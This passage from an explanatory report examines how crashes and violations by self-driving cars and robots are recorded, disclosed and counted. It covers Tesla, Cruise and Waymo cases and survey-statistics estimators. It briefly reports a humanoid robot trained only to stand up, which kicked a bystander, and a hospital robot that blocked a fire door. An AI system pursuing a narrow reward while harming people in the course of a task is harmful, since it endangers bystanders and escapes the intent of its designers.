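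Most competing manufacturers the investigators asked knew even less, because they relied mainly on customers to report crashes. A simple count of reports could therefore make Tesla look worse than a company that heard about fewer of its crashes. NHTSA said it had not relied on such a comparison and had also looked at the circumstances of the crashes.

Tesla's current practice seems to be broader. *FSD total miles driven safety stats website launched*, a thread on an owners' forum, quotes Tesla as saying that it learns of "major or minor collisions" through telemetry. Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard about its Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, reports 99% fewer minor collisions during motorway lane changes with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. FSD can handle more of the driving than Autopilot but still needs driver supervision.

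Tesla now counts at least some crashes in which no airbag deployed. The smaller the bumps the cars report, the more complete the count. Missed bumps distort a comparison between two groups of Teslas less than a comparison with police data, because the cars in both groups use similar recorders. The comparison between Teslas would still mislead if the cars in one group missed more bumps than those in the other.

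### Five seconds or thirty

Once a company knows about a crash, it has to decide whether the automated system was involved. Tesla counts a crash as an FSD crash if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before the collision. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, quotes Tesla's explanation that drivers need time to recognise a hazard and take control. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* also reports Tesla's statement that the window covers cases where the system itself aborts shortly before the impact.

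Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these statistics (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They object that five seconds is too short, because dangerous behaviour by the system can force a driver to take over moments before a crash. NHTSA's own rule for crash reports uses 30 seconds.

At 100 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 140 metres in five seconds and 830 metres in thirty. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver intervenes two seconds before impact, both the five-second and thirty-second windows include the crash. If the driver swerves away, loses control and hits a tree seven seconds after intervening, only the thirty-second window includes it. But the longer window also includes a crash in which the driver switches the system off, drives normally for 25 seconds and then hits another car while looking at a phone. This is acceptable for a reporting rule,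 because an investigator can sort the cases afterwards. A published crash rate based on the longer window would attribute some unrelated crashes to the system.

Among the Autopilot crashes, NHTSA found 55 in which the driver seemed to have accidentally switched off the steering while the speed control stayed on. In 43 of these, the crash followed less than five seconds later. The other 12 either took longer or had no usable time, so a five-second limit could leave out some relevant cases. The proportion can't be applied to FSD, because these were a special kind of crash and involved an older system.

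A better solution would be to store the time between disengagement and impact for every crash, and to publish crash counts for several time windows. A ring buffer that saves only the last ten seconds before an impact can't show whether the system was active 25 seconds before it. A short log entry for each disengagement could show this and would need very little storage.

Markey and Blumenthal also criticise how Tesla compared its cars with others. Tesla counted its own crashes in which airbags deployed but compared them with federal data on crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed, a broader category that includes many milder crashes. This is like giving two robots different triggers and concluding that the one with the stricter trigger has fewer accidents. According to the senators, Tesla acknowledges that poor connections and damaged communication systems can affect which events it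 captures.

A company can receive recordings of events that never enter its crash statistics. The letter cites a Reuters investigation in which former Tesla employees described seeing near misses with children in video from the cars. These events don't appear in the federal crash data because no collision followed. The employees watched the video, but their job was to label road markings and other details in it.

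The public sees even less, because Tesla redacts the descriptions in its crash reports. According to Electrek, Tesla accounts for about 85% of the reports that US rules require for driver-assistance systems, or nearly 4,000 crashes, although its drivers probably also use such systems for more miles than any other company's drivers. To get around the redactions, Electrek's journalists have been matching the reports to news stories about fatal accidents. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) covers three more cases that an ongoing investigation has identified. Under the 30-second rule, a system can count as "engaged" even if it was not in control at impact, and the redactions make it hard to check whether it was.

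### What Cruise's car recorded

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then moved forward again, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise and General Motors commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to report on how Cruise had handled the accident, and Cruise released the report (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about those at General Motors. An annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent explains what the car did.

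According to Exponent, the car's software had lost track of the pedestrian's position and mistook the frontal collision for one at the side, so the car tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The first stop lasted less than a tenth of a second. The car began moving again 1.8 seconds after it first touched the pedestrian, and reached 7.7 miles per hour (12 km/h). It finally stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

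Several videos of the accident existed by the next morning. Luu's notes on the report are useful here because they list all of them with their times:

| Available from | Video | What it showed | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:29 p.m. | 3 seconds, low resolution | The moments after the collision | Cruise's remote-assistance centre |
| 9:32 p.m. | 14 seconds, nine views | Both collisions, but not the dragging | Cruise staff, and the police that night |
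| 10:04 p.m. | 21 seconds, a slowed-down version of the 14-second video | The Nissan hitting the pedestrian, but not the dragging | Journalists |
| 2:14 a.m. | 45 seconds, nine views | The whole accident, including the dragging | Cruise staff, once they received a link at 6:28 a.m. |

Cruise staff also cut 4-second and 12-second versions from the 14-second video. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that anyone showed regulators the 4-second version, and concluded on balance that nobody showed them the 12-second version.

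The 14-second video doesn't include the car's second movement, so the recording window must have ended within about two seconds of the car hitting the pedestrian. Another nine seconds would have been enough to show everything, because the car came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after first contact. A rule to stop recording as soon as the car stood still would not have helped, because the car drove on after less than a tenth of a second.

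The full data took longer to upload. Cruise could not start copying it until the police let the company take the car back to its premises, where the transfer began at 1:30 a.m. The system prioritised the collision video and had it ready 44 minutes later. But it notified staff only after it had processed all the car's data, so for more than four hours nobody knew the video was there.

Cruise had other evidence of the car's movement. A contractor at the scene took over 100 photos and videos, some showing a trail of blood that indicated how far the car had moved. These were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. At 3:45 a.m., the company's director of systems integrity worked out from the remote-assistance data that the car had driven on for one or two car lengths, and he posted this in a channel with 77 employees. According to Cruise's own interview notes, one remote operator had seen the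 car "already pulling over to the side". Cruise did not interview the operators until 10 and 12 October.

The recorder and the upload process therefore explain why Cruise's first press release, at 12:53 a.m., did not mention the dragging, but not what the company told people later that day. By 6:28 a.m. the car had sensed, saved and uploaded the event, and the video was available to staff. More than 100 employees learned of the dragging before the first meetings with officials.

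### What Cruise told others

The following table shows what different groups saw on 3 October and when they got access to the full 45-second video.

| Audience | What Cruise showed or said on 3 October | Access to the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Tried to show the full video at 10:30 a.m. over a poor connection | Received a copy at 1:40 p.m. that day |
| California's motor vehicle department (DMV) | Held a video meeting at 11:30 a.m.; the two sides disagree about what it showed | Received a copy on 13 October |
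| California Public Utilities Commission | Described the accident by phone without mentioning the dragging | Received a copy on 19 October |
| San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | Showed the full video several times from 3:30 p.m. | Watched it that afternoon |
| Journalists | Showed the 21-second version | Never saw it |

Cruise planned to play the video for regulators and answer their questions. Its staff did not point out the dragging in any of these meetings, although notes from their preparation for the NHTSA meeting call the second movement the "biggest issue candidly". During that meeting, the video kept freezing or going blank. At one point the presenter paused it after the first impact to answer questions and never resumed it. Soon afterwards, a company lawyer wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again.

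In the afternoon meeting with city officials, the same person played the same video without connection problems, and the officials quickly asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it. So the recording was good enough for people who could watch it properly. In the earlier meetings, Cruise could have made up for the poor connection by saying in one sentence what the car had done.

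Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by about 7 a.m. and decided not to change the company's public account, so the connection does not explain what journalists were told. Press staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA on 3 and 10 October and included it only in the third, in early November.

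Quinn Emanuel blames poor leadership, bad judgement and a lack of coordination, and concludes that the evidence does not establish an intention to mislead regulators. The strongest support for this conclusion is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours. But the lawyers heard only Cruise's side of the meetings, and they found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Cruise accepts that its staff did not mention the dragging in those first meetings.

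The car had recorded more than the 45 seconds. On 10 October, the DMV asked for all nine camera views, from a minute before the car touched the pedestrian until the police told the remote operator to disable the automated system. Three days later, Cruise showed DMV officials about nine minutes of video from only six views, and its staff blamed technical issues for the omission. The missing views included those from the lower front cameras, which showed the impact and the second movement most clearly. The officials asked for the nine-view video instead, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second version that day.

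Cruise could not prove what it had shown the DMV on 3 October. Most of its employees who had attended remembered the full video, while the DMV maintained that the footage had ended when the car first stopped. Cruise's security analysts confirmed from the presenter's computer that he had the 45-second file and had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but they could not establish which file he had played or whether he had played it to the end. The incident database was also limited, since it recorded who had opened it but not which photos from the scene they had viewed. There was no such dispute with NHTSA about its copy, because Cruise had uploaded the file and both sides knew when it arrived.

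## Cases that outside cameras and witnesses brought to light

After the Cruise accident, California's officials depended on the company for video of what its car had done. In Austin, Texas, the school district had its own video of Waymo's driverless taxis passing stopped school buses. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped while a bus with flashing red lights loads or unloads children. None of the Waymo cars hit anybody, so a system that saves data only after an impact would have kept no record of these incidents.

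### The software release and the first events

Waymo gave its account in the recall report it filed in December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). On 20 August 2025, the company released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do, and the release reached the fleet broadly in mid-September. The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way. The car then drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm (a fold-out stop sign on its side) extended. Because the software treated driving on as the right response, it probably had no error to flag.

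The first event that Waymo traced to this behaviour happened on 22 September. A car slowed to 5 miles per hour (8 km/h) for a school bus, then carried on before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo found it through field monitoring, and no citation followed.

On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. This may be the event in Waymo's report, but only the date links them. Waymo did not name a city, and it described a car that slowed down, whereas the Atlanta car stopped.

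A local television station, WXIA-TV, broadcast video of the Atlanta car that month, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October, citing media reports. Its file listed one incident, but the investigators thought others were highly likely, given what they had learned from Waymo and the roughly two million miles its cars drove each week.

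The Atlanta case also prompted Austin's school district to search its own footage. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that all 519 of the district's buses have had cameras since 2024. The bus drivers had not told the district's police about any Waymo cars, assistant chief Travis Pickford said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The police found the violations by reviewing the video. They eventually had 19 clips, recorded between 19 August, the first day of classes, and 14 November, according to Hoodline (2025). In one case, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it and while the student was still in the road, according to a district letter quoted in Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped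 School Buses* (2026).

So the district had the evidence, but nobody had noticed the pattern. That is understandable, because its cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and the system treats a Waymo car like any other vehicle that fails to stop. A handful of violations by the same registered owner would hardly stand out until somebody searched for that owner.

### Who found the problem

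According to Waymo's report, its own engineers analysed an increase in October in the rate at which its cars were passing buses with the stop arm out, and found the cause. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release. The cars received it between 5 and 17 November.

Austin's officials give a different account. Hoodline reports that they first contacted Waymo in late October. Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the company must have known about the violations, since it had paid every ticket on time. He said that Waymo's representatives at first rejected the district's view that the cars were a threat to students when the two sides met in November.

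Both accounts can be true. Waymo can monitor its whole fleet, so its engineers could see a rate rising, which nobody could have worked out from 19 clips. But the report doesn't say on which day in October the analysis took place, so it may have started before the NHTSA inquiry or because of it. It is also unclear when field monitoring found the event of 22 September, which Waymo only later identified as the first of its kind. An engineer may not look at a recording until weeks after the car makes it.

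The paid tickets don't prove much about what the engineers knew either, because a company can pay a fine without telling the people who write its software. But they suggest that Waymo had an outside record of each ticketed pass. Someone could have matched the time and place on a ticket with the car's log and found out why the car drove on.

### Twelve citations and twenty passes

Waymo reported 12 citations related to the behaviour in the recall. By early December, the district was speaking of 20 passes in Austin alone. These figures look contradictory, but they count different things:

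| Count | Source | What it includes | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Waymo | Citations that Waymo connected with the behaviour in the recall | 25 September to 14 November 2025 |
| 19 | Austin school district | Passes on stop-arm video, whatever the cause | 19 August to 14 November 2025 |
| 24 | Austin school district | Passes, whatever the cause | August 2025 to mid-January 2026 |
| 25 | Austin school district police | Tickets to Waymo | August 2025 to early March 2026 |

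A citation exists only if somebody outside the company recorded the pass and followed it up. Waymo's first known event had no citation, so the 12 citations leave out at least one event that Waymo attributes to the software. The true number of such events is at least 13.

The district's count is also broader because it doesn't depend on why the car drove on. Even if all 12 citations came from Austin, at least seven of the 19 passes there would fall outside Waymo's figure. Some of these may have involved a different fault. The recall covers cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus and then set off again, but Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport service, told School Transportation News that some cars had not stopped at all. The dates also suggest a different fault in some cases, since the district's period begins almost five weeks before Waymo's first known event, and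 any pass in August would have come before most cars had the new software.

Atlanta may have had earlier cases too. Its schools had recorded nine passes since May 2025, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). The new release can't have caused any that happened before 20 August.

An outside commentator named Riggs defends Waymo on this point in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He looked into the Austin cases and concluded that they differed, and that Waymo was not entirely at fault in every one. That seems plausible, but it is also concerning, because if the passes had several causes, fixing one cause would not prevent the passes that resulted from the others.

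### After the correction

On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the district that the software updates were in place. Two weeks later, the district's lawyer replied that five more violations had occurred since that letter. The lawyer demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law, but Waymo refused.

The five violations are weaker evidence against the correction than they appear. The update did not reach every car until 17 November, and the district's 19 clips end on 14 November. If the five are among those clips, the cars involved may still have had the old software. Waymo could have settled this by checking which version each car was running, and its recall report confirms that it has this information. But when Waymo told the district that the problem had been dealt with, most of the rollout may not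 have happened yet.

After federal officials learned of the district's complaint, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo on 24 November. The letter, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at the times in question, whether it had a software fix, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December. The company announced the recall three days later, saying that it believed the recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service around schools (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

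The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which Waymo owned and had already updated. It put the company's chronology on the public record, including the event of 22 September, which no outsider is known to have reported.

In early December, the district lent Waymo seven school buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two of its cars. After that, Hafezizadeh said, Waymo had "another two or three violations". On 19 December, Blad reports, a Waymo car drove through an opposing lane as a child was about to cross the road and board a bus. Every car had the update by then, so a missing update, which could explain the early November violations, cannot explain this one.

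### A wrong answer from a person

A camera on the bus could never have revealed the cause of one of the later violations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't impose rules, described the cause in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Just before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car contacted remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere advises the car, which stays in control. The prompt read, "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the car waited, a fourth vehicle passed. Then an agent in Novi,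 Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

The car behaved well until it received the answer. It stopped when others didn't, and its software sent the right query. The failure in the recall was different because the software decided without help that the car should move. An update that corrects that decision would not necessarily help when a person gives the software false information.

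Someone reading the log afterwards could easily miss the mistake. Suppose each request for help produces a line with the time, the question, the answer and what the car did next:

07:55, active school bus signals?, No, proceeded

Every log entry is accurate, in that the agent did say "No" and the car did proceed. If an auditor searched for cars that passed a bus with active signals, this car might not come up, because the agent's recorded answer is that the signals were inactive. A search for cars that ignored their remote assistants wouldn't find it either, because the log would make the violation look like an approved manoeuvre.

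To find the error, the auditor needs evidence of the lights and stop arms from a source other than the agent. The car's own camera images would probably be enough, if the car kept them. The images the agent saw would be even more useful, because they could show whether the agent overlooked a clear signal or had a poor view of it. The two problems would call for different remedies, such as better training for the first and a better picture for the second. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the agent said "No".

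A reviewer could also pick answers at random and have a second person answer from the same images without seeing the first answer. This would measure how often agents are wrong, provided the images are good enough for the second person to answer correctly.

The NTSB is also investigating the other passes in Austin, including one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. It has not yet determined the probable cause. When it opened the investigation on 23 January, it expected to finish in 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

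### Did the recall work?

NHTSA took up the case again in November 2026, when it opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the company said it had finished the update. NHTSA has not found that the remedy failed, and it will also investigate what caused the incidents.

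Saying that most incidents came after the software update can mislead, because the period from the August release to the end of the update lasted about three months and the period since then has been much longer. Waymo also started service in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio in February 2026. More incidents could therefore have happened after the update even if each car had become less likely to pass a stopped bus. Measuring that likelihood requires dividing the number of passes by the number of times Waymo cars met a stopped bus. Outsiders can't do this because NHTSA's filing keeps the manufacturer's count and the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

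Even the full count would not show whether Waymo's software correction worked. It may have worked as designed if the later cars drove on because agents had misinformed them, but it failed if they again set off to get out of the bus's way. The two cases look the same on the bus's stop-arm video, so NHTSA needs the cars' internal records to tell them apart. The video is still essential because it can reveal a pass that the car's log records as correct.

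Waymo responded to the new inquiry by saying that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, particularly for Austin, where every bus has cameras and the police had been issuing tickets regularly. It is weaker evidence for places where the buses have no cameras or nobody checks the footage. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

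Waymo has also said that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are, which may be right. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were not Waymo's, and a survey-based estimate that Blad cites puts illegal passes in the United States at 42 million a year. But a fair comparison again needs the number of encounters, this time for both groups. Waymo gives its number as "thousands" a week across the country, and there is no count of the Austin drivers who stopped to set against the city's 7,000 passes a year.

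### Robots that hit or nearly hit people

Outside video has also drawn attention to humanoid robots. The Vietnamese news site Kenh14 describes a widely shared clip of a G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, performing for a crowd in China. The robot lost its balance, fell, and began flailing its arms and legs, apparently trying to get up. A man, reportedly its operator, rushed in to hold it, and it kicked him in the nose. Later in the clip, he is squatting on the ground with his nose bleeding.

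Eren Chen, who shared the video and says he works for another robot maker, Booster Robotics, blamed reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error from rewards. He thinks current training teaches the robot to do whatever it takes to stand up again. Chen may work for a competitor, and confirming his explanation would require the robot's training setup and data. The explanation is at least coherent. If the reward depends only on getting up, the robot gets no penalty for kicking a bystander, much as the hospital robot got none for blocking a fire door.

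A log of this incident could well list a fall followed by a recovery attempt. The joint data might show that a leg met resistance, but pushing against the floor also causes resistance. The video clearly shows that the leg made contact with a face.

Some cases come to light through a witness, without public video. According to Kenh14, a whistleblower at the American humanoid maker Figure AI described a robot that malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, leaving a deep dent in the steel door and narrowly missing an employee. This is one person's allegation, and Kenh14 gives no response from Figure. Any surviving robot records from that moment could help confirm or refute it. A dent would show that something hit the door, but not how close the employee was standing.

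### What nobody filmed

These cases came to light because a camera or a person happened to be in the right place, so they don't show how many others there were. Los Angeles' school district told Blad that it had no documented traffic violations around its buses. Waymo's cars may have committed none there, or they may have illegally passed buses when nobody was filming, or on footage that nobody searched, as happened in Austin until the Atlanta video appeared.

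Crashes show how much an outside record can miss. The City of Austin keeps a public list of problems with self-driving cars, including collisions, near misses and blocked traffic, which had reached 230 entries by March 2026. For 2024, the city recorded two collisions involving a self-driving car, while The Texas Tribune counted "fewer than two dozen" in NHTSA's data. The two sources may define a collision differently, but the city probably didn't hear about most of them. NHTSA's data provides a second list of crashes to compare with the city's, but it doesn't cover a car that passes a school bus without touching anybody. Estimating how often that happens unnoticed requires checking hours of driving in which nobody reported a problem.

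## Finding and counting unflagged behaviour

On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on Tesla's driverless taxis because a petitioner claimed they exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), a one-page summary of the file, puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles and lists four reported incidents, three of them from social media. These reports may justify a closer look, but NHTSA can't work out from them how often the taxis speed past schools, because the list leaves out every case that nobody reported and the summary doesn't include how many times the taxis drove through an active school zone.

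An auditor with complete recordings can estimate the rate of unflagged behaviour by checking randomly chosen hours. If the recordings are incomplete, the auditor can get a rougher estimate by comparing two separate lists of events.

### Why flagged events don't give the rate

Suppose ten hospital robots, each operating ten hours a day, record everything they do for 100 days. Triggers flag 100 of the 10,000 recorded hours. Reviewers watch all 100 and find 12 cases of a robot brushing past a patient.

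The reviewers found 12 touches in the 100 flagged hours they watched, out of 10,000. Twelve is the total only if no robot touched a patient in the other 9,900 hours. Multiplying by 100, because the reviewers watched 1% of the time, gives 1,200, which is probably too high. The triggers respond to hard braking and contact, so touches are probably much more common in the flagged hours than in the rest.

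Statisticians call this selection bias. Whether a moment ends up in the flagged data depends on what happened in it:

flagged events = all events × chance that an event gets flagged

Twelve flagged touches mean there were 15 touches in total if the triggers flag 80% of them, or 600 if they flag 2%. The flagged data fit both totals equally well, and collecting more of the same data doesn't help. After another 100 days, the auditor might have 24 flagged touches and still not know what share the triggers catch.

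Trends in flagged events can mislead for the same reason. If the maker lowers a threshold and the number of flagged touches doubles, the robots may be behaving as before. The flagged touches may also differ from the rest, because a trigger mostly catches harder touches. An auditor who studied only these would get a wrong idea of how the robots usually touch people, and perhaps of why.

Random selection avoids the bias because the chance of checking an hour doesn't depend on what happened in it. The auditor can number the hours from 1 to 10,000 and have a computer draw from them, so an hour in an empty corridor is as likely to be picked as an hour on a crowded ward. The auditor should write down what counts as a touch before anyone starts watching. A touch that spans two hours can count towards the hour in which it began.

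### When reviewers find nothing

Suppose that reviewers check 300 randomly chosen hours and don't see a single touch. The robots may never touch anyone, or the reviewers may have drawn 300 lucky hours. If touches happen independently of each other at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−λ*n*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, we set this chance to 5%:

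e^(−300λ) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0 / 300 = 0.01

The 3.0 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If the true rate were higher than one touch per 100 hours, the reviewers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing nothing. This shortcut is called the rule of three, and it puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 3/*n* after *n* hours without an event. At the upper limit of one touch per 100 hours, 100,000 hours of operation would mean about 1,000 touches. The review is therefore far from showing that the robots are safe, although the true number could be zero.

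Reviewers also miss some touches. If they notice only 70%, 300 hours of review are equivalent to 210 hours of perfect review, and the limit rises to 3/210 per hour, or about 1,430 touches in 100,000 hours. An auditor can measure the share that reviewers notice by planting test events in the recordings, or estimate it by having a second person review the same hours.

The limit applies only to the hours the auditor could sample. The hospital robot in the earlier example had 40.5% coverage, so 100,000 hours of operation would leave 40,500 hours of detailed data. With perfect reviewers, the limit for those hours would be 405 touches. The review would give no limit for the other 59,500 hours.

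The calculation also assumes that touches don't come in bursts. If one robot with a faulty sensor touches 30 people in an afternoon and the fleet touches nobody for the rest of the year, 300 random hours could easily miss that afternoon. Drawing the hours one at a time across all robots and days helps, because hours from the same robot and day tend to resemble each other. Thirty complete ten-hour days would also add up to 300 hours, but they would contain less information.

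### Adding a random sample to the flagged events

An auditor can check both flagged and random hours. In the example with ten robots, the reviewers found 12 touches in the 100 flagged hours. Suppose they also check a random 1% of the 9,900 unflagged hours, which is 99 hours, and find three more touches.

Because each unflagged hour had a 1 in 100 chance of selection, each touch found there represents about 100 touches. The flagged hours were certain to be checked, so each touch found in them represents only itself. In general, each event counts as one divided by the chance that the reviewers would check that hour:

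estimated total = 12 / 1 + 3 / 0.01 = 312

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which survey statisticians also use when some people are more likely than others to be surveyed. It gives an estimate of about 312 touches, or 3.1 per 100 hours, which is between the two wrong answers of 12 and 1,200. If the estimate is right, the triggers flagged only 12 of the 312 touches, or about 4%, a share that can't be calculated from the flagged data alone.

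The estimate is imprecise because it depends mostly on three events. Using the standard 95% limits for independent events, a count of three could plausibly come from a long-run average anywhere between 0.62 and 8.77. Multiplying these limits by 100 and adding the 12 flagged touches gives a range of 74 to 889. If a 10% sample turned up 30 touches, the estimate would still be 312, but the range would narrow to about 214 to 440. Reviewers would have to watch 990 hours instead of 99.

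A second person should check each touch found in the random sample, because mistaking one harmless moment for a touch would add 100 to the estimated total. Missed touches make the estimate too low. If the reviewers caught 70% of the touches in both kinds of hours, the corrected total would be 312 / 0.7, or about 446.

The auditor can often get a little more out of the same 99 hours by spending them unevenly. Suppose the robots spent 1,900 of the unflagged hours on wards and 8,000 elsewhere, and the auditor expects about 9 touches per 100 hours on the wards and 1 per 100 hours elsewhere. A rule called Neyman allocation multiplies the size of each group by its standard deviation, which measures how much the hours in that group differ from each other. For rare, independent events, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the hourly rate, so it is 0.3 on the wards and 0.1 elsewhere:

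wards: 1,900 × 0.3 = 570

elsewhere: 8,000 × 0.1 = 800

The wards should therefore get 570 / 1,370 of the review time, or about 41 hours, compared with about 19 in a simple random sample. Each touch found on a ward then counts as 46 touches, and each touch found elsewhere counts as 138. If the expected rates are about right, this allocation makes the range roughly an eighth narrower.

If they are wrong, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased, as long as every hour has some chance of selection. If an auditor leaves out the charging room, assuming nothing happens there, the total will omit any behaviour in that room.

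### Comparing two lists of events

Random review requires recordings, but some robots keep data only when a trigger fires. An auditor may still be able to estimate how many events the triggers missed by comparing them with another source, such as the building's cameras. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check how many in a second catch have a mark.

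Suppose the robots' triggers flagged 40 collisions in a month, and staff found 30 on footage from the building's cameras. The triggers had flagged 12 of those 30, or 40%. If they also flagged 40% of all collisions, the total was 100 (40 ÷ 0.4).

This simple calculation tends to be too high when the overlap is small, so statisticians often use Chapman's version. With *a* events on one list, *b* on the other and *m* on both, it gives:

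(*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1 = (41 × 31) / 13 − 1 ≈ 97

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different collisions, so about 39 seem to be missing from both. By the usual formula, the standard error of the estimated total is about 16, and the 95% range for the total is roughly 65 to 129.

The formula assumes that both lists cover the same month and places, and that the auditor can tell when two entries describe the same collision. Matching entries can be difficult. If the camera clock runs two minutes behind the robot's and the auditor therefore fails to match 3 of the 12 pairs, the estimate rises from 97 to 126.

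A more serious problem is that the two sources may tend to catch the same collisions. A hard collision is likely to fire a trigger, and it is also easier to see on video than a light touch. The following invented numbers produce exactly the same lists as before:

| | Hard collisions | Light touches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Triggers caught | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Cameras caught | 15 | 15 | 30 |
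| Both caught | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The triggers catch 80% of the hard collisions and none of the light touches. The cameras catch 30% of the hard collisions and 10% of the light touches. The two sources are independent among the hard collisions, since the cameras also catch 30% of the 40 that fired a trigger. But when the auditor puts both kinds on the same lists, Chapman's formula still gives an estimate of 97, less than half of the 200 that occurred.

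Separating the two kinds helps with the hard collisions, for which the formula gives 49. For the light touches it gives 15, which is just the number caught on camera. A source that never registers light touches can't help estimate how many of them another source missed.

The estimate can also be too high. If staff reviewed footage mainly from corridors where they knew the robots' sensors worked badly, the lists would overlap less than if they were independent. With 6 shared collisions instead of 12, the estimate would be 181.

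This method is unsuitable for lists that depend directly on each other, such as the Austin school district's videos of Waymo cars and the tickets that its police wrote from those videos. A third source would let an auditor test whether two of the lists overlap more than expected, but collisions that no source can register would still be missing.

### What record review found in hospitals

Hospitals have a similar problem measuring how often treatment harms patients, because staff don't report every case. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding such cases in the same patients.

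The researchers randomly selected 795 records of adults who had stayed in one of three large American hospitals for more than 24 hours in October 2004. They counted any unintended physical injury that medical care had caused or contributed to, if it needed extra monitoring, treatment or time in hospital, or led to death. They didn't consider whether the injury was preventable.

Four trained reviewers, none of them doctors, searched each record for clues such as an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a medicine or the use of an antidote. When they found one, they investigated whether the patient had come to harm, and two doctors served as second-stage reviewers. Medical researchers call such clues triggers, but reviewers use them only to search existing records, and they don't affect what data the hospital keeps.

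The researchers compared this method with the hospitals' own voluntary reports and with the Patient Safety Indicators, which search the codes that a hospital assigns when a patient leaves:

| Method | Harmful events | Share of the 393 |
|---|---|---|
| Record review | 354 | 90.1% |
| Automated indicators | 35 | 8.9% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 1.0% |

Record review found about ten times as many events as the automated indicators and almost 90 times as many as the voluntary reports. Classen and colleagues estimate that a third of the patients were harmed at least once. At one hospital, a local team also reviewed everything on file about the patients, including their earlier and later care and their bills. By that standard, the record review had identified 94.9% of the patients who were harmed, the automated indicators 5.8% and the voluntary reports none.

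The three counts add up to exactly 393, the total number of events, so either no two methods found the same event or the researchers credited each event to only one method. The second explanation seems more likely, but the published counts aren't enough to confirm it. Assuming no overlap, Chapman's formula applied to the record review and the automated indicators gives 355 × 36 − 1, or 12,779 events in 795 hospital stays. That estimate is absurdly high, particularly as the thorough check suggests that record review missed few of the affected patients.

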